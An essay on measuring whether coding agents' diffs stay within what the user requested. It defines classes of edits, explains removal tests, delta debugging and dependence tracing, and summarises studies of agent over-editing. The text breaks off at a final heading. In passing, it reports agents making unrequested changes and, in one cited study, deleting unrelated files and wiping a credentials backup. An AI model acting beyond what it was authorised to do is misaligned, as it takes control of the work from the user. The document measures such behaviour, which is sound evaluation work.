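# Necessary collateral edits and unrequested changes in delegated coding tasks

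## The request, the diff and what a scope metric has to decide

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that changes software on a person's instructions. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *best practices* for it, the user describes what they want, and the agent reads the files, runs commands and makes the changes while the user watches, redirects it or walks away. Somebody then has to judge the agent's edits.

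Unrequested edits are hard to judge because one change to working software usually requires others. If someone renames a function, every line that uses the old name stops working, and a good agent repairs those lines unasked. But agents also make unrequested edits that aren't necessary, and the two kinds look much the same to someone reading the diff, since the request mentioned neither. Whether the edits were necessary can't be judged from the size of a patch either. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu found in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) that agents' patches are larger than developers' patches for the same tasks, but a long patch may consist entirely of work that the request made necessary.

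Some vocabulary is necessary before going further. A *repository* is the folder that holds a project's files together with the history of their changes. A *diff*, or patch, is the list of lines that differ between two versions of those files. The usual notation puts a minus before an old line and a plus before its replacement:

```diff
- label = format_price(item.total)
+ label = format_price(item.total, order.currency)
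```

This diff changes one line, counting a rewritten line once. The line is a *caller* because it uses a function from elsewhere in the code, `format_price`, and passes it the values in brackets, called arguments. A function's *signature* is its name plus the list of arguments it takes. A file that uses something from another file or an outside library needs an *import*, a line, normally at the top, that gives its location. A *test* is code that runs other code and checks the result, so that developers find out early when they break something.

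Tools write a good part of any repository. Most projects use libraries, which are packages of code that other people publish, and list them in a project file, often with a loose requirement such as "version 2 or later". A program called a package manager picks exact versions of those libraries and everything they depend on, and records them in a *lockfile* so that every machine installs the same thing. A *generated file* is one that a program writes from other files, and people normally don't edit it. A *formatter* changes the layout of code, such as line breaks and spacing, without changing what the code does. These tools often process a whole file at once, so a person who runs one to change a single line may get back dozens of changed lines.

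### Fourteen edits for one request

In an invented example, a web shop written in Python has a function `format_price` that turns a number into text such as "$19.99". The owner asks a coding agent to "make format_price take a required currency argument instead of always printing dollars". When the agent finishes, the tests pass and the diff has 114 changed lines in fourteen edits.

| Edit | What the agent changed | Lines |
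|---|---|---|
| E1 | The function `format_price` itself | 6 |
| E2–E4 | Three callers of the function, one line each | 3 |
| E5 | An import line | 1 |
| E6 | An update to an existing test | 2 |
| E7 | A new test | 8 |
| E8 | A reference page in the documentation that gave the old signature | 3 |
| E9 | The project file, which now names a new formatting library that E1 uses | 1 |
| E10 | The lockfile: 9 lines for the new library, 32 lines of version bumps for unrelated ones | 41 |
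| E11 | A type-stub file, after a fresh run of its generator | 4 |
| E12 | The formatter's changes to `invoice.py`: 2 lines because a call grew longer, 36 lines of old formatting | 38 |
| E13 | A null check in a neighbouring function | 5 |
| E14 | A fix to an unrelated rounding bug | 2 |

The formatting library in E9 formats amounts of money and is unrelated to the formatter in E12, which lays out code. A version bump moves a library to a newer release. A type-stub file lists functions' signatures and the kind of value each argument should be, for other tools to use. A null check guards against a missing value.

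A first attempt at scoring this diff might use a literal reading of the request, in which only lines inside the one function it names are in scope. E1's 6 lines are inside that function. The other 108 of the diff's 114 lines are outside it, so the agent scores 95% out of scope.

That number is hard to take seriously, because the rule treats E2, a line that calls the function in question, the same as E14, a fix to a bug unrelated to currencies. The opposite rule, which allows any edit as long as the tests pass, is no better, because it scores the whole diff, including the rounding fix, as 0% out of scope. Neither rule accounts for how an edit relates to the request.

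Lines are also a poor unit for measuring scope. The lockfile and `invoice.py` make up 79 of the 114 lines, or 69%, so the result of a line-counting metric depends mostly on how the output of two tools is classified. E14, which changes an amount that the shop computes, accounts for only 2 lines.

### What the score is for, and its two errors

A *scope metric* scores how closely a diff keeps to what the user requested. The main reason to have one is code review. A reviewer has to work out what changed, whether the change is safe and how it relates to the old code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) argues that a correct but bloated diff makes this work harder and hides faults that no test covers. In its opening example, GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line bug in a function by deleting five lines and inserting 60. The long repair passes the same five tests as the one-line repair, so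 test results can't distinguish them. A scope metric could, and people might then use it to rank agents, direct reviewers to the doubtful parts of a diff, or train models.

A scope metric can err by flagging an edit that the request made necessary or by accepting one that it didn't.

The first error penalizes an agent for making edits the task needs, and in training the penalty can be large. Zhu and colleagues trained models with a reward based on excess, meaning how much further a repair departs from the faulty code than the smallest known repair does. A passing repair received 0.1 minus its excess and a failing one received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a broken one. This is defensible when the trainer knows the smallest repair. If the reference repair had omitted lines that the program needed, the same formula would have rewarded the model for omitting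 them too. The second error does less obvious harm. Unrequested changes go through with a good score, and a reviewer who trusts the score reads them less carefully.

Zhu and colleagues largely avoided the first error by planting one or two small faults in each of 400 working Python functions, which averaged about 10 executable lines. The smallest repair reverses the planted faults and never touches more than two lines. Anything a model changes beyond that counts as *over-editing*. This measure still sometimes counts valid fixes as over-editing. One annotator audited 100 passing repairs with high excess, and among the cases clear enough to decide, 82% contained unnecessary edits while the rest were valid alternative fixes. Zhu and colleagues also excluded feature work and restructuring, because those tasks often require wide changes. The shop's currency request is feature work, and nobody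 has a list of the lines it needs.

One substitute for that list is a human developer's patch for the same task. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares agents' patches with these reference patches by counting modified files, added plus deleted lines, and modified functions or methods. It calls equal counts "scope parity". The paper uses the counts to describe what an evaluator receives beyond a test result, and they work well enough for that. They would be a poor way to judge scope, because extra changes in one place can offset missing changes in another. For example, an agent that fails to update two callers but fixes an unrequested two-line rounding bug can end up with the same line count as the developer.

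Another shortcut is to exempt whole kinds of edit. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) measures whether an agent changed anything of substance, so it ignores changes to comments, documentation and tests. That exemption suits its question, but in a scope metric it would leave E6, E7 and E8 unexamined, along with a rewritten manual or a deleted test. It also wouldn't fix the shop's score, because adding it to the rule about the named function still leaves 95 of the 114 lines, or 83%, out of scope.

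Goel and colleagues tested the question more directly. They undid one block of a diff at a time, reran the tests, and called the block unneeded if the tests still passed. When they applied this method to patches by human developers, it marked 33% of the blocks as unneeded. Some of those blocks may be real surplus, since developers over-edit too. But when Goel and colleagues wrote extra probes to check whether undoing a block changed the program's behaviour, it did for 84% of the suspect blocks they probed. The existing tests had never exercised that behaviour. With the probes added, the 33% fell to 3%. The lower figure deserves somewhat less weight, because the stronger check counts a block as needed when its effect matches the developer's version of the program, and a developer's own block will almost always match.

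The same study gives limited evidence about the second error. Goel and colleagues compared their flags on agents' patches with a cruder sign of straying, code outside every function the developer had touched. Only 43% of the flagged blocks were outside those functions. Of all the blocks outside them, 62% were flagged and the other 38% were treated as needed. Neither the 43% nor the 62% is an error rate, because an agent can solve a problem properly in a different place from the developer, and it can add unneeded code inside the right function. But these two reasonable readings of "out of scope" disagree on a large share of the code, which is a reason to define the classes of edit before counting anything.

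### Requested, forced, expected and discretionary edits

A smaller request than the shop's shows the classes more cleanly. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename the function `send_mail` to `send_email`.

A *requested edit* directly carries out what the request names. Here that is the change to the line that defines the function.

A *forced edit* is one whose omission would make the build, the type check, an existing test or a mandatory tool check fail after the requested edit is made. The build turns source files into a program that can run. A type check looks for mismatched kinds of value without running the code, and a mandatory tool check is any automatic check that a change must pass before the project accepts it. For example, if the request renames `send_mail` and a test reaches a line in another file that still calls the old name, the test crashes, so updating that call is a forced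 edit.

An *expected edit* is one that the requested edit calls for, either to follow the project's rules or to keep existing text accurate, although leaving it out breaks nothing. Some projects require a changelog entry for every renamed function. If `send_mail` is renamed, a tutorial that tells readers to call it by that name is wrong, even though every check still passes.

A *consequential edit* is a forced or expected edit that traces back to the request. Suppose the request is to rename a function, and the agent also makes the function retry after a failed delivery, using a new library. The program now fails unless the project file has an entry for that library, so the entry is forced. But it is needed only for the retries, which the rename didn't call for, so it isn't consequential. A *discretionary addition* is an edit that is neither requested nor consequential, which here includes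 both the retries and the entry.

Model developers draw a similar line in their advice to users. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the agent to "Only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary", which roughly covers requested and forced edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that calls for minimal, focused changes and for documentation updates "as necessary", which also allows some expected edits. Both leave the hard part, deciding what is necessary, to the agent's judgement. That may be adequate for a prompt, but a metric needs a procedure that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

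An agent can also do too little. A consequential edit that it fails to make is a *missing edit*. A metric that counts only surplus edits would give an empty diff a perfect score. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model sometimes adds steps nobody requested, and the instruction it recommends tells the model not to quietly narrow or widen the task.

None of these classes is a judgement of quality, and a discretionary addition may be excellent code. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat doing more than the user asked as a problem of authorisation, not capability. Their examples, such as agents deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials, are more serious than an unneeded null check, but the distinction also applies to edits. Whether E14 repairs the rounding bug correctly is a separate question from whether the shop's owner asked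 for the repair. Qu and colleagues also found this behaviour difficult to measure, because when the prompt spells out what the agent may touch, the agent matches that wording instead of inferring the boundary. The shop owner's request includes no such list and doesn't mention callers, lockfiles or invoices, so a metric has to derive the boundary from the request and the repository.

Several of the fourteen edits are hard to classify even with the definitions. E1 uses the new library, so the current program needs E9, but a developer could perhaps have written E1 without any library. E10 and E12 each mix lines with different causes in a single file, so any single verdict on either file will be partly wrong. E7 tests behaviour that the request introduced, but the request doesn't mention tests.

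## Testing whether an edit is necessary by taking it out

A forced edit is one whose absence makes a check fail, so the obvious test is to take the edit out and run the checks. E2 is one of the three calls that the agent updated in the web shop. Suppose someone reverts that line, keeps the other thirteen edits and runs the tests. The old line calls `format_price` without the currency that the function now requires, so Python raises an error and any test that reaches the line fails. If they instead revert only E14, the rounding fix, the old bug comes back, but all the tests pass as long as no existing test checks that amount.

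This is the *removal test*. It works on *units*, which are blocks of changed lines that someone can revert (put back to their earlier form) on their own. It also requires an *oracle*, the check that decides whether a version of the code is acceptable, such as a build, a test suite or a comparison of behaviour. Goel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write the test as a formula:

```
n(u) = 1 − O(S_T ⊖ u)
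```

S_T is the state of the files after the agent's last step, u is one unit, and S_T ⊖ u is that state with u reverted. O is 1 for a version the oracle accepts and 0 for one it rejects. So n(u) is 1 if the files fail without the unit, meaning that the unit is needed, and 0 if they pass. The formula makes sense only if the whole patch passes, since otherwise a failure after the removal would not show that the unit was needed.

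The *necessity precision* of a patch, or NP, is the share of its k units that are needed:

```
NP = (n(u1) + n(u2) + … + n(uk)) / k
```

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` (Python's value for "nothing") when it receives an empty string, but raises an error instead. The developer's fix adds two lines. An imagined agent submits four units: a guard that checks the argument's type (u1), the fix itself (u2), a renamed local variable (u3) and a line that writes to a debugging log (u4). The task's test fails if u2 is removed but still passes if any one of the other three is removed, so NP is 1/4.

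The score depends on how the changes are divided into units. Goel and colleagues treat an unbroken block of changed lines in one file as a unit, merge two blocks if at most one unchanged line lies between them, and count a new or deleted file as a single unit. In the example, the renamed variable is one unit. If its uses were further apart, each would be a separate unit, and reverting only one would leave a name that the program doesn't define. A test that ran that line would fail, so the pointless rename would be counted as several necessary edits.

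### Delta debugging and the meanings of "minimal"

The removal test comes from *delta debugging*, a way of finding the cause of a failure by automatic trial. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB that no longer worked with Zeller's graphical front end. The release differed from the previous one by 178,000 lines. Zeller's program applied some of the changes to the old release, built and tested the result, and used the outcome to choose which changes to try next. It found the single change responsible within a few hours.

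Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used delta debugging to shrink inputs that make a program fail. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier manuscript by Zeller, describes the algorithm. It cuts the input in two, and if either half still crashes the program, it continues with that half. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, tries each piece alone and then tries the input with each piece left out. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the crash disappear. The algorithm reduced 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line. The removal test uses the same logic, but it keeps whatever a pass depends on instead of whatever a failure depends on.

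"Minimal" can mean several things, and some take far more computation to find than others. The *global minimum* is the smallest patch that the oracle accepts. Even a search restricted to parts of an existing diff has to try every combination of edits, and n edits have 2^n combinations. The shop's fourteen edits have 16,384 combinations. On the longer of Goel and colleagues' two sets of tasks, a patch averages about 28 units, which gives more than 268 million. The smallest acceptable patch may also contain code that the agent never wrote, in which case no search through the agent's diff would find it.

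A patch is *1-minimal* if removing any single unit makes the oracle reject it. Checking this takes only fourteen runs for the shop, and NP equals 1 exactly when a patch is 1-minimal. However, the check doesn't test combinations. Zeller notes in the manuscript that removing two or more changes at once may still produce a smaller set that does the same job.

The *semantic minimum* is the smallest change to a program's behavior, rather than its text, that satisfies a specification. A constraint solver can look for it, but someone has to write the specification first, and the shop's owner wrote only one sentence. Goel and colleagues note that specifications are rarely available, and that when tests are used instead, repairs tend to fit the tests too closely. They settled for 1-minimality, and a scope metric for everyday requests probably has to use it too.

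### Agents and developers under the same test

Goel and colleagues applied the removal test to 7,660 *trajectories*, which are records of the steps an agent took on a task. The trajectories came from 18 models, all running in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. In each, the agent had *resolved* its task, meaning its final patch passed the tests supplied with the task. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 Python tasks, and 932 from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

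Goel and colleagues used the task's own tests as the oracle and ran them in its official test environment. Some of those tests fail before a correct fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and catch damage to the rest of the program. SWE-bench Verified resets the test files before grading, so a test that the agent wrote can't affect the result and is almost always classed as unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore used only code units for their main results, which raised the agents' mean NP from 0.472 over all units to 0.887.

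They also graded developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way, for comparison. Developers averaged 0.864 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.785 on DeepSWE, where the agents averaged 0.797. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. On these figures, most agents are no worse than developers at keeping unneeded code out of a patch.

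Developers averaged 0.864 per patch, although 33% of their code units were unneeded. The two figures are compatible because the 33% pools all 1,317 units, which gives long patches more weight, while 0.864 is an average over patches. About half of the developers' patches have only one code unit. Reverting it restores the original program, which fails the task's tests, so the patch automatically scores 1. Among patches with at least two code units, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75. Those averages are a better guide to how much surplus a patch contains when it could contain any.

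### Behaviour that no test runs

The developers' figure fell from 33% to 3% once probes checked behaviour that the tests never ran. The design of that stronger check also affects the comparison between developers and agents.

A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the probes, which are short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. Goel and colleagues ran each probe on the agent's finished patch, on the same patch with one unit reverted, and on the developer's patch. They reclassified a unit as needed if reverting it changed the results and the developer's program behaved like the agent's finished one. This applied to 35.5% of the 3,559 agent units they probed. For another 44.6%, reverting the unit also changed the program's behaviour, but the developer's program behaved like the version without the unit, so they left it classified as unneeded.

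They also tried a more generous rule, under which a unit is needed if its removal changes any behaviour that the probes can detect. The three rules give different answers about who over-edits:

| A unit counts as needed if its removal… | Agents' mean NP | Developers' mean NP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails the task's tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| fails the tests, or changes behaviour that the developer's program shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
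| fails the tests, or changes any behaviour the probes detect | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The results for individual models also depend on how necessity is judged. When the test is agreement with the developer's program, twelve models score significantly below the developers and none scores significantly above them. When any change in behaviour is enough to count an edit as necessary, fourteen score significantly above the developers and one significantly below.

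The −4.5 is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. The rule compares developers' edits with the developers' own program, which already made the 3% less impressive. An agent's edit passes only if the developer's program happens to behave the same way, so an edit that handles an odd input in a different but sensible way fails. The rule therefore probably exaggerates the agents' surplus. The generous rule has the opposite fault. In the shop, it would count E14 as needed because undoing the rounding fix changes an amount, even though nobody requested the fix.

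None of the three oracles is neutral, so a necessity score means little unless the oracle is named. Goel and colleagues make the same point, and also want a developer baseline from the same oracle reported. They treat the share of units not needed to pass the tests as an upper limit on the real surplus. That seems right, because when they used removal to prune patches automatically, most of the needed code they lost by mistake implemented behaviour that none of the available tests ran.

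The removal test has another limit as a scope metric, which better tests wouldn't remove. It can show that an edit is forced, but it can't distinguish an expected edit from a discretionary addition when the checks pass without either. For example, reverting E8, an expected documentation fix, breaks nothing, and neither does reverting E14, a discretionary addition.

### Thirty-one edits that all count as needed

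Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the wording of an error message in a Java program. The agent corrects it, and also renames the function `load` to `loadSettings` and updates the thirty places that call it. The diff has 32 units, and the user requested only one of them.

If someone reverts the line that defines the function, thirty callers use a name that no longer exists. If someone reverts one caller instead, that caller uses a name that no longer exists. The build fails either way, so all 31 units of the rename count as needed. Provided a test checks the wording of the message, NP is 32/32, a perfect score. But the removal test also works for a group of units, G:

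```
n(G) = 1 − O(S_T ⊖ G)
```

If G is the whole rename, the program builds and passes its tests without it, so n(G) is 0 even though n(u) is 1 for every unit u in G. The patch is 1-minimal, meaning that no single unit can be removed without breaking the build or a test, but 31 of its 32 units are unnecessary and only 1 (3%) serves the request.

Delta debugging has the same difficulty. In the GDB paper, Zeller describes changes that imply each other and so can only be applied together. He gives a failed build a third outcome, "unresolved", besides pass and fail, and his algorithm responds by trying other combinations. The formula for n(u) has only two outcomes, so a version that doesn't build counts as a failure. This is correct for a forced edit: reverting E2 causes a failure, and that is why E2 is forced. But a failed build shows only that the remaining edits don't work without the missing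 one, not which of the edits should have been there in the first place.

Removing edits one at a time can also make a necessary edit look unneeded. If an agent adds a check for a missing value to a function and a second one to its caller, either check may be enough to keep the tests passing. Each then counts as unneeded, although the program needs at least one of them. Goel and colleagues have good evidence that this is rare. They removed all 2,717 units that the developer-based oracle had marked as unneeded, taking out all of those in a patch at once, and 99.8% of the patches still passed.

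That experiment doesn't cover the rename, though, because every unit of the rename counts as needed and so none would have been among the 2,717. Goel and colleagues list one-at-a-time removal as a limitation, but they don't estimate how often unneeded edits count as needed only because they depend on each other. The agents' 0.887 may therefore include some unneeded edits that the method can't detect.

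### A library needed only because of the agent's route

The removal test shows that E9, the project file's entry for the new formatting library, is necessary. Without that entry, a fresh installation lacks the library, so E1 can't import it and the tests fail.

But the agent could have written E1 without the library, for example with a short table that matches currency codes to symbols. Then the patch would not have included E9 or the lockfile lines for the library. The removal test can't account for this because it holds the rest of the agent's work fixed, so an edit it identifies as needed is needed only given everything else the agent did.

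A comparison with the global minimum would take the alternative into account, but someone would first have to write that alternative and decide whether it was a fair substitute. The short table might not be one, because prices in yen have no decimal places and some currencies put the symbol after the amount. A developer who considered these cases might well choose the library too.

### Tracing each edit back to the request

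The rename shows that a metric has to revert edits together when they don't work separately, which requires identifying which edits depend on which. *Chianti* (Ren, Shah and colleagues, 2003) describes a tool that does this for Java. The tool compares two versions of a program and breaks the difference into twelve kinds of *atomic changes*, including adding an empty class, adding an empty method (a function that belongs to a class) and changing the body of a method.

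It then determines which atomic changes have to come before others. Nobody can add a method to a class that doesn't exist yet. Likewise, if an edit adds a method m to class C, and a call to it inside method n of class D, the call depends on the new method. Ren and colleagues write this as

```
AM(C.m()) ≺ CM(D.n())
```

where AM stands for adding a method, CM for changing a method's body, and the sign between them for "has to come before". The relation is a partial order, which means that it fixes the order of some pairs of changes and leaves other pairs free. It also carries over from link to link: if a call needs a method and the method needs a class, the call needs the class.

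Chianti was designed to identify which tests a revision might affect, and which changes could be responsible when a test behaved differently. In six months of revisions to one Java project, an affected test depended on average on fewer than 6% of the atomic changes. This is encouraging for a scope metric, since tracing dependences would be useless if every change in a diff depended on the others. However, the result covers only tests in a single project, and the share may differ for requests. *Crisp*, a tool that uses Chianti's output, comes closer to what a metric has to do, because it lets a programmer apply selected parts of an edit to the original program and guarantees that the intermediate version compiles.

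A scope metric can use the same relation. It starts with the requested edits, adds the edits they need, then the edits those need, and so on until there are none left to add. In the shop example, E1 makes the currency argument required, which is safe only if no caller still omits it, so E1 needs E2, E3 and E4. E1 also uses the new library, so it needs E9. None of these edits needs E13, the null check in the neighbouring function.

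An edit has the same status as the edit that forces it. The thirty callers of `loadSettings` had to change because the function was renamed, but nobody requested the rename, so the edits to the callers are as discretionary as the rename. If the user had asked for the rename, the same thirty edits would be necessary consequences of the request.

The direction of the dependence matters. E7, the new test, depends on E1 because it calls `format_price` with a currency, but E1 doesn't depend on E7, so the rule doesn't accept E7 as forced. A metric that accepted every edit *connected* with a requested one would let the agent add any feature that called `format_price` somewhere.

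An edit can have more than one cause, and it is consequential if at least one chain of causes leads back to a requested edit. Suppose the agent had also written an unrequested function for printing receipts, and both this function and E1 used the new library. E9 would still be consequential, because E1 would need it even if the receipt function were removed.

One extra run can then check the result by reverting all the edits outside the collected set together and running the oracle. In the error-message example, this puts the old name back in all 31 places, the program builds, and the test of the message passes. If the oracle rejects the reverted version, the analysis has probably missed a link, and delta debugging can search the reverted edits for the ones that are needed. In the shop example, this run would also remove E8, the documentation page, without any failure, so the metric still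 needs another way to judge expected edits.

E9 is a consequential edit, because E1 forces it and E1 carries out the request. If the owner dislikes having a new library, that is an objection to how the agent wrote E1. A metric that counted E9 as surplus would penalize the agent for declaring a library that its code uses, and would give a better scope score to an agent that forgot the declaration and broke the program.

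The verdict would be different if the owner or the project's rules had forbidden new libraries, or if only an unrequested part of E1 used the library, as in the earlier example of a rename that came with unrequested retries. In the second case, E9 would have the same status as that part. But the library in the shop example formats amounts in different currencies, which is what the owner wanted the function to do. A metric should at most note that E9 depends on the agent's route, so that a reviewer knows a different E1 could have avoided it.

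### What tracing costs and what it can't settle

The main drawback is that someone has to build the dependence analysis for each programming language. Chianti handles only Java and assumes that both versions of the program compile. Ren and colleagues themselves called its running time "disappointing". Even in Java, dependences can be hard to see. In one of their examples, a class has a method `foo` that accepts any object of type X, and an edit adds a second `foo` for a narrower type, Y. An existing call that passes a Y now goes to the new method, even though the call itself hasn't changed.

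Python, the shop's language, is harder because a program can build a function's name as text while running and then call that function, so inspecting the source code isn't guaranteed to find every caller. Goel and colleagues had planned to trace dependences between units as small as single statements, but switched to blocks of lines because these work in any language and can be reverted exactly. The switch made it practical to study DeepSWE's five languages, but it also meant the method could not catch the rename.

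Guessing which edits belong together takes less work. Zeller suggests grouping changes that someone made at the same time, that affect the same file or function, or that mention the same identifiers. Grouping by identifier would catch the rename in almost any language, since all 31 edits contain `loadSettings`. But it doesn't show which edit depends on which, and it would also put E7 with E1, because both mention `format_price`. It is good enough for choosing which edits to revert together, but not for deciding which of them inherits the other's status.

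The extra run is more likely to reveal a link the analysis missed than one it added by mistake. If the analysis misses a link, the metric may flag an edit that the request made necessary, but the program will often fail without that edit, which exposes the mistake. If the analysis wrongly links a requested edit to an addition, the addition stays in the program during the extra run, and the run passes. Reverting each collected edit separately would expose a lone addition such as E13, but not a whole group like the rename.

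The size of the units also involves a trade-off. Chianti treats all the changes inside one method as a single change. If the agent had put an unrequested null check inside `format_price`, the check would have been part of the same change as E1, and the two would have been judged necessary or unnecessary together. Smaller units would separate them, but would also produce more broken intermediate versions and require more test runs. Goel and colleagues' patches already contain more than 56,000 units, most of which needed their own test run.

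Even a perfect analysis of the dependences between edits could only show which edits are necessary once we know which others carry out the request. Someone still has to read the request and decide that. This is easy in the shop example, because the owner named the function and described the change. If the owner had written "clean up the pricing code", a reasonable person could defend the null check, the rounding fix or even a rename as part of the request, and the dependences would give no reason to prefer one reading over another.

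## Callers, imports and types: edits the programming language forces

In the web shop, the owner's wording makes E1 the requested edit, and Python's rules determine much of what else must change. In software engineering, *change impact analysis* means finding the code that a change affects. Developers do this while editing so that they don't miss anything, and a scope metric can use the same analysis afterwards to check whether the request explains an edit the agent made.

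### From a changed element to the code that depends on it

*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) automated this analysis to guide GPT-4 through changes that spanned whole repositories. The rules for following a change don't depend on the model, so it doesn't matter here that GPT-4 is long out of date. CodePlan distinguishes between *seed edits*, which come from the task description, and *derived edits*, which earlier edits make necessary. This distinction is close to the one between requested and forced edits.

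In the paper's opening example, a repository uses a complex-number library whose function `create_complex` used to return a pair of numbers and now returns an object of a new type, `Complex`. The seed edit adapts the repository's function `func`, which calls `create_complex`, so that `func` returns a `Complex` object too. Another function, `process`, still treats the result of `func` as a pair, so the build fails until someone changes `process`. The change to `process` is a derived edit, even though `process` never calls the library itself.

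To find `process`, CodePlan first builds a *dependency graph*, a map of the repository in which labelled links connect pieces of code. One link records that `process` calls `func`. After each edit, CodePlan compares the old and new code and classifies the change. The edit to `func` is a signature change, because CodePlan counts the return type as part of the signature. Each kind of change has a rule about which links to follow, and for a signature change CodePlan follows the links to the callers. The model then edits `process`, and CodePlan classifies that edit and applies the rules again. When no edits remain, it runs the build or another check, and any errors start a new round.

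In object-oriented programming, a *class* is a template for objects, which combine data, stored in *fields*, with methods that work on the data. A *constructor* is code that sets up a new object. A child class inherits its parent class's methods and can replace, or *override*, some of them.

| What changed | Code that may have to change too |
|---|---|
| Body of a method | Its callers, but only if the change affects an object that they can reach |
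| Signature of a method | Its callers, and the versions of the method in parent and child classes |
| Field | Statements that use it, the constructors of its class, and parent and child classes |
| Declaration of a class | Code that creates objects of the class, and parent and child classes |
| Signature of a constructor | Code that creates objects of the class, and parent and child classes |
| Import | Statements that use what it imports |

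CodePlan uses *escape analysis* to decide whether a change to a method body requires examining the method's callers. The analysis determines whether the change affects an object that code outside the method can also reach. Suppose an edit makes a method sort a list of orders before printing it. Sorting a copy has no effect on other code, but sorting the caller's own list may break code that relied on the old sequence. CodePlan examines the callers only in the second case.

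A function can also affect its callers through the errors it raises. *WideSWE*, a benchmark of changes across several repositories, includes a task on the PHP framework Symfony in which an agent replaced Symfony's code for creating objects with calls to a new interface. *WideSWE* (2026) reports that the agent let the new interface's errors through to callers that expected Symfony's own. PHP signatures don't list the errors a function can raise, so a rule about signatures would not cover this case. The missing edit was probably in the agent's own code, which could have converted the errors so that no caller had to change.

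Bairi and colleagues give two reasons why build errors are an unreliable guide to which edits a change forces. The first is that some changes affect other code without causing an error. If a function returns False where it used to return True, the program still builds, although the callers now behave differently. The second is that a build can report an error in the wrong place. If the request changes a method's signature in a child class, the parent's version has to change too, but the build reports the child's method as the one that doesn't fit. An agent that simply tried to remove the error would undo the requested edit. When Bairi and colleagues guided the model with build or type errors alone, none of their six repositories passed the final checks, while five did with CodePlan.

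However, the rules only find code that *may* have to change, and CodePlan's prompt lets the model answer "No changes". *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) shows how large the gap between possible and necessary edits can be. It counts a statement as impacted if the values that statement reads can differ between the old and new versions of a program. In the paper's example, a developer makes three small changes to a C program, two of which leave its behaviour as it was. A standard analysis, which follows data from statement to statement, marks most of the program as impacted, although only one unchanged line is. Even that line needs no edit, because it prints whatever character it receives. The paper's more precise method reduced the set of impacted statements by 35% on average over 322 changes.

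A scope metric that counted every edit to impacted code as in scope would therefore include far too many edits. Confirming that an edit was necessary requires the removal test, because the dependency graph can only show why it might be.

### How far a forced change can spread

Forced edits can greatly outnumber the edits that cause them. Bairi and colleagues studied a repository from a company that was replacing its logging library. It had 63 seed changes and 375 derived ones. In a much smaller Python project, a one-line seed edit led to ten derived changes. Bairi and colleagues chose repositories in which many changes depended on each other, so these ratios aren't typical, but a metric still has to be able to accept ratios this high.

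Renaming one class can force edits in many others. *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories* (Kawrykow and Robillard, 2011) describes a *commit*, a set of changes saved together, in the file-sharing program Azureus. It modified 77 methods in 55 classes and affected over 700 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. According to the developer's note, the only change was renaming the class `Constants` to `ConstantsV3`.

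Kawrykow and Robillard wrote a tool to detect such changes and ran it on more than 24,000 commits from seven Java projects. Depending on the project, between 2.6% and 15.5% of the updates to existing methods consisted entirely of what they call *non-essential* differences. Azureus had the lowest share, so a project's average is a poor guide to how much a single rename can change. The share was higher in large commits, at 14.2% for commits that updated at least 20 methods and 2.6% for those that updated one to three.

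Kawrykow and Robillard call a change "non-essential" if it is cosmetic, generally preserves behaviour and is unlikely to reveal much about the code it modifies. Researchers mine project histories to predict bugs or to learn which parts of a program tend to change together, and a rename distorts the results because it touches many methods for little work. Kawrykow and Robillard count the rename itself as essential and the updates elsewhere as non-essential, but they also call those updates a "necessary by-product", since the program wouldn't compile or run without them. If a user asks for the rename, those updates are forced edits.

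The same category also includes edits that nothing forces, such as renaming local variables or adding the Java keyword `this` where it has no effect, so a scope metric can't reuse the category. Of the 7,211 wholly non-essential updates, 6,314 (88%) involved the consequences of a rename. If someone had asked for those renames, a metric that flagged all 7,211 updates would mostly flag forced edits.

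A *driver* is the code through which an operating system controls a device. Drivers rely heavily on functions in the rest of the system, and when one of those functions changes, every driver that uses it has to change too. Padioleau, Lawall and Muller (2006), in *Understanding Collateral Evolution in Linux Device Drivers*, named these adjustments *collateral evolutions*. Such adjustments made up as much as 35% of the lines of driver code modified between one version of Linux and the next.

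Some collateral evolutions are not forced edits. *Documenting and Automating Collateral Evolutions in Linux Device Drivers* (Padioleau, Lawall and colleagues, 2008) describes a change to 19 driver files. Linux developers had removed two functions that drivers used to obtain and release a record, and the system began to pass the record to the drivers as an argument instead. The drivers had to accept the new argument and stop calling the removed functions. The developers also deleted a check that the record existed, since the system was now supposed to supply one every time. The requested change made this check pointless but didn't force anyone to delete it, because the drivers would still build with the check in place and it would never find a record missing.

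The same paper presents Coccinelle, a tool that lets a developer describe a collateral evolution once, as a pattern, and apply it everywhere. Padioleau and colleagues tested it on 62 past changes that affected over 5,800 driver files. The patterns updated more than 93% of the files completely, and one pattern of under 50 lines was enough for over 500 files. In such cases, the interface determines both where the new code goes and what it must be. The tests also revealed maintainers' mistakes in over 150 files, so even a careful project's history is an imperfect record of which edits were necessary.

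### Predicting the edits in advance

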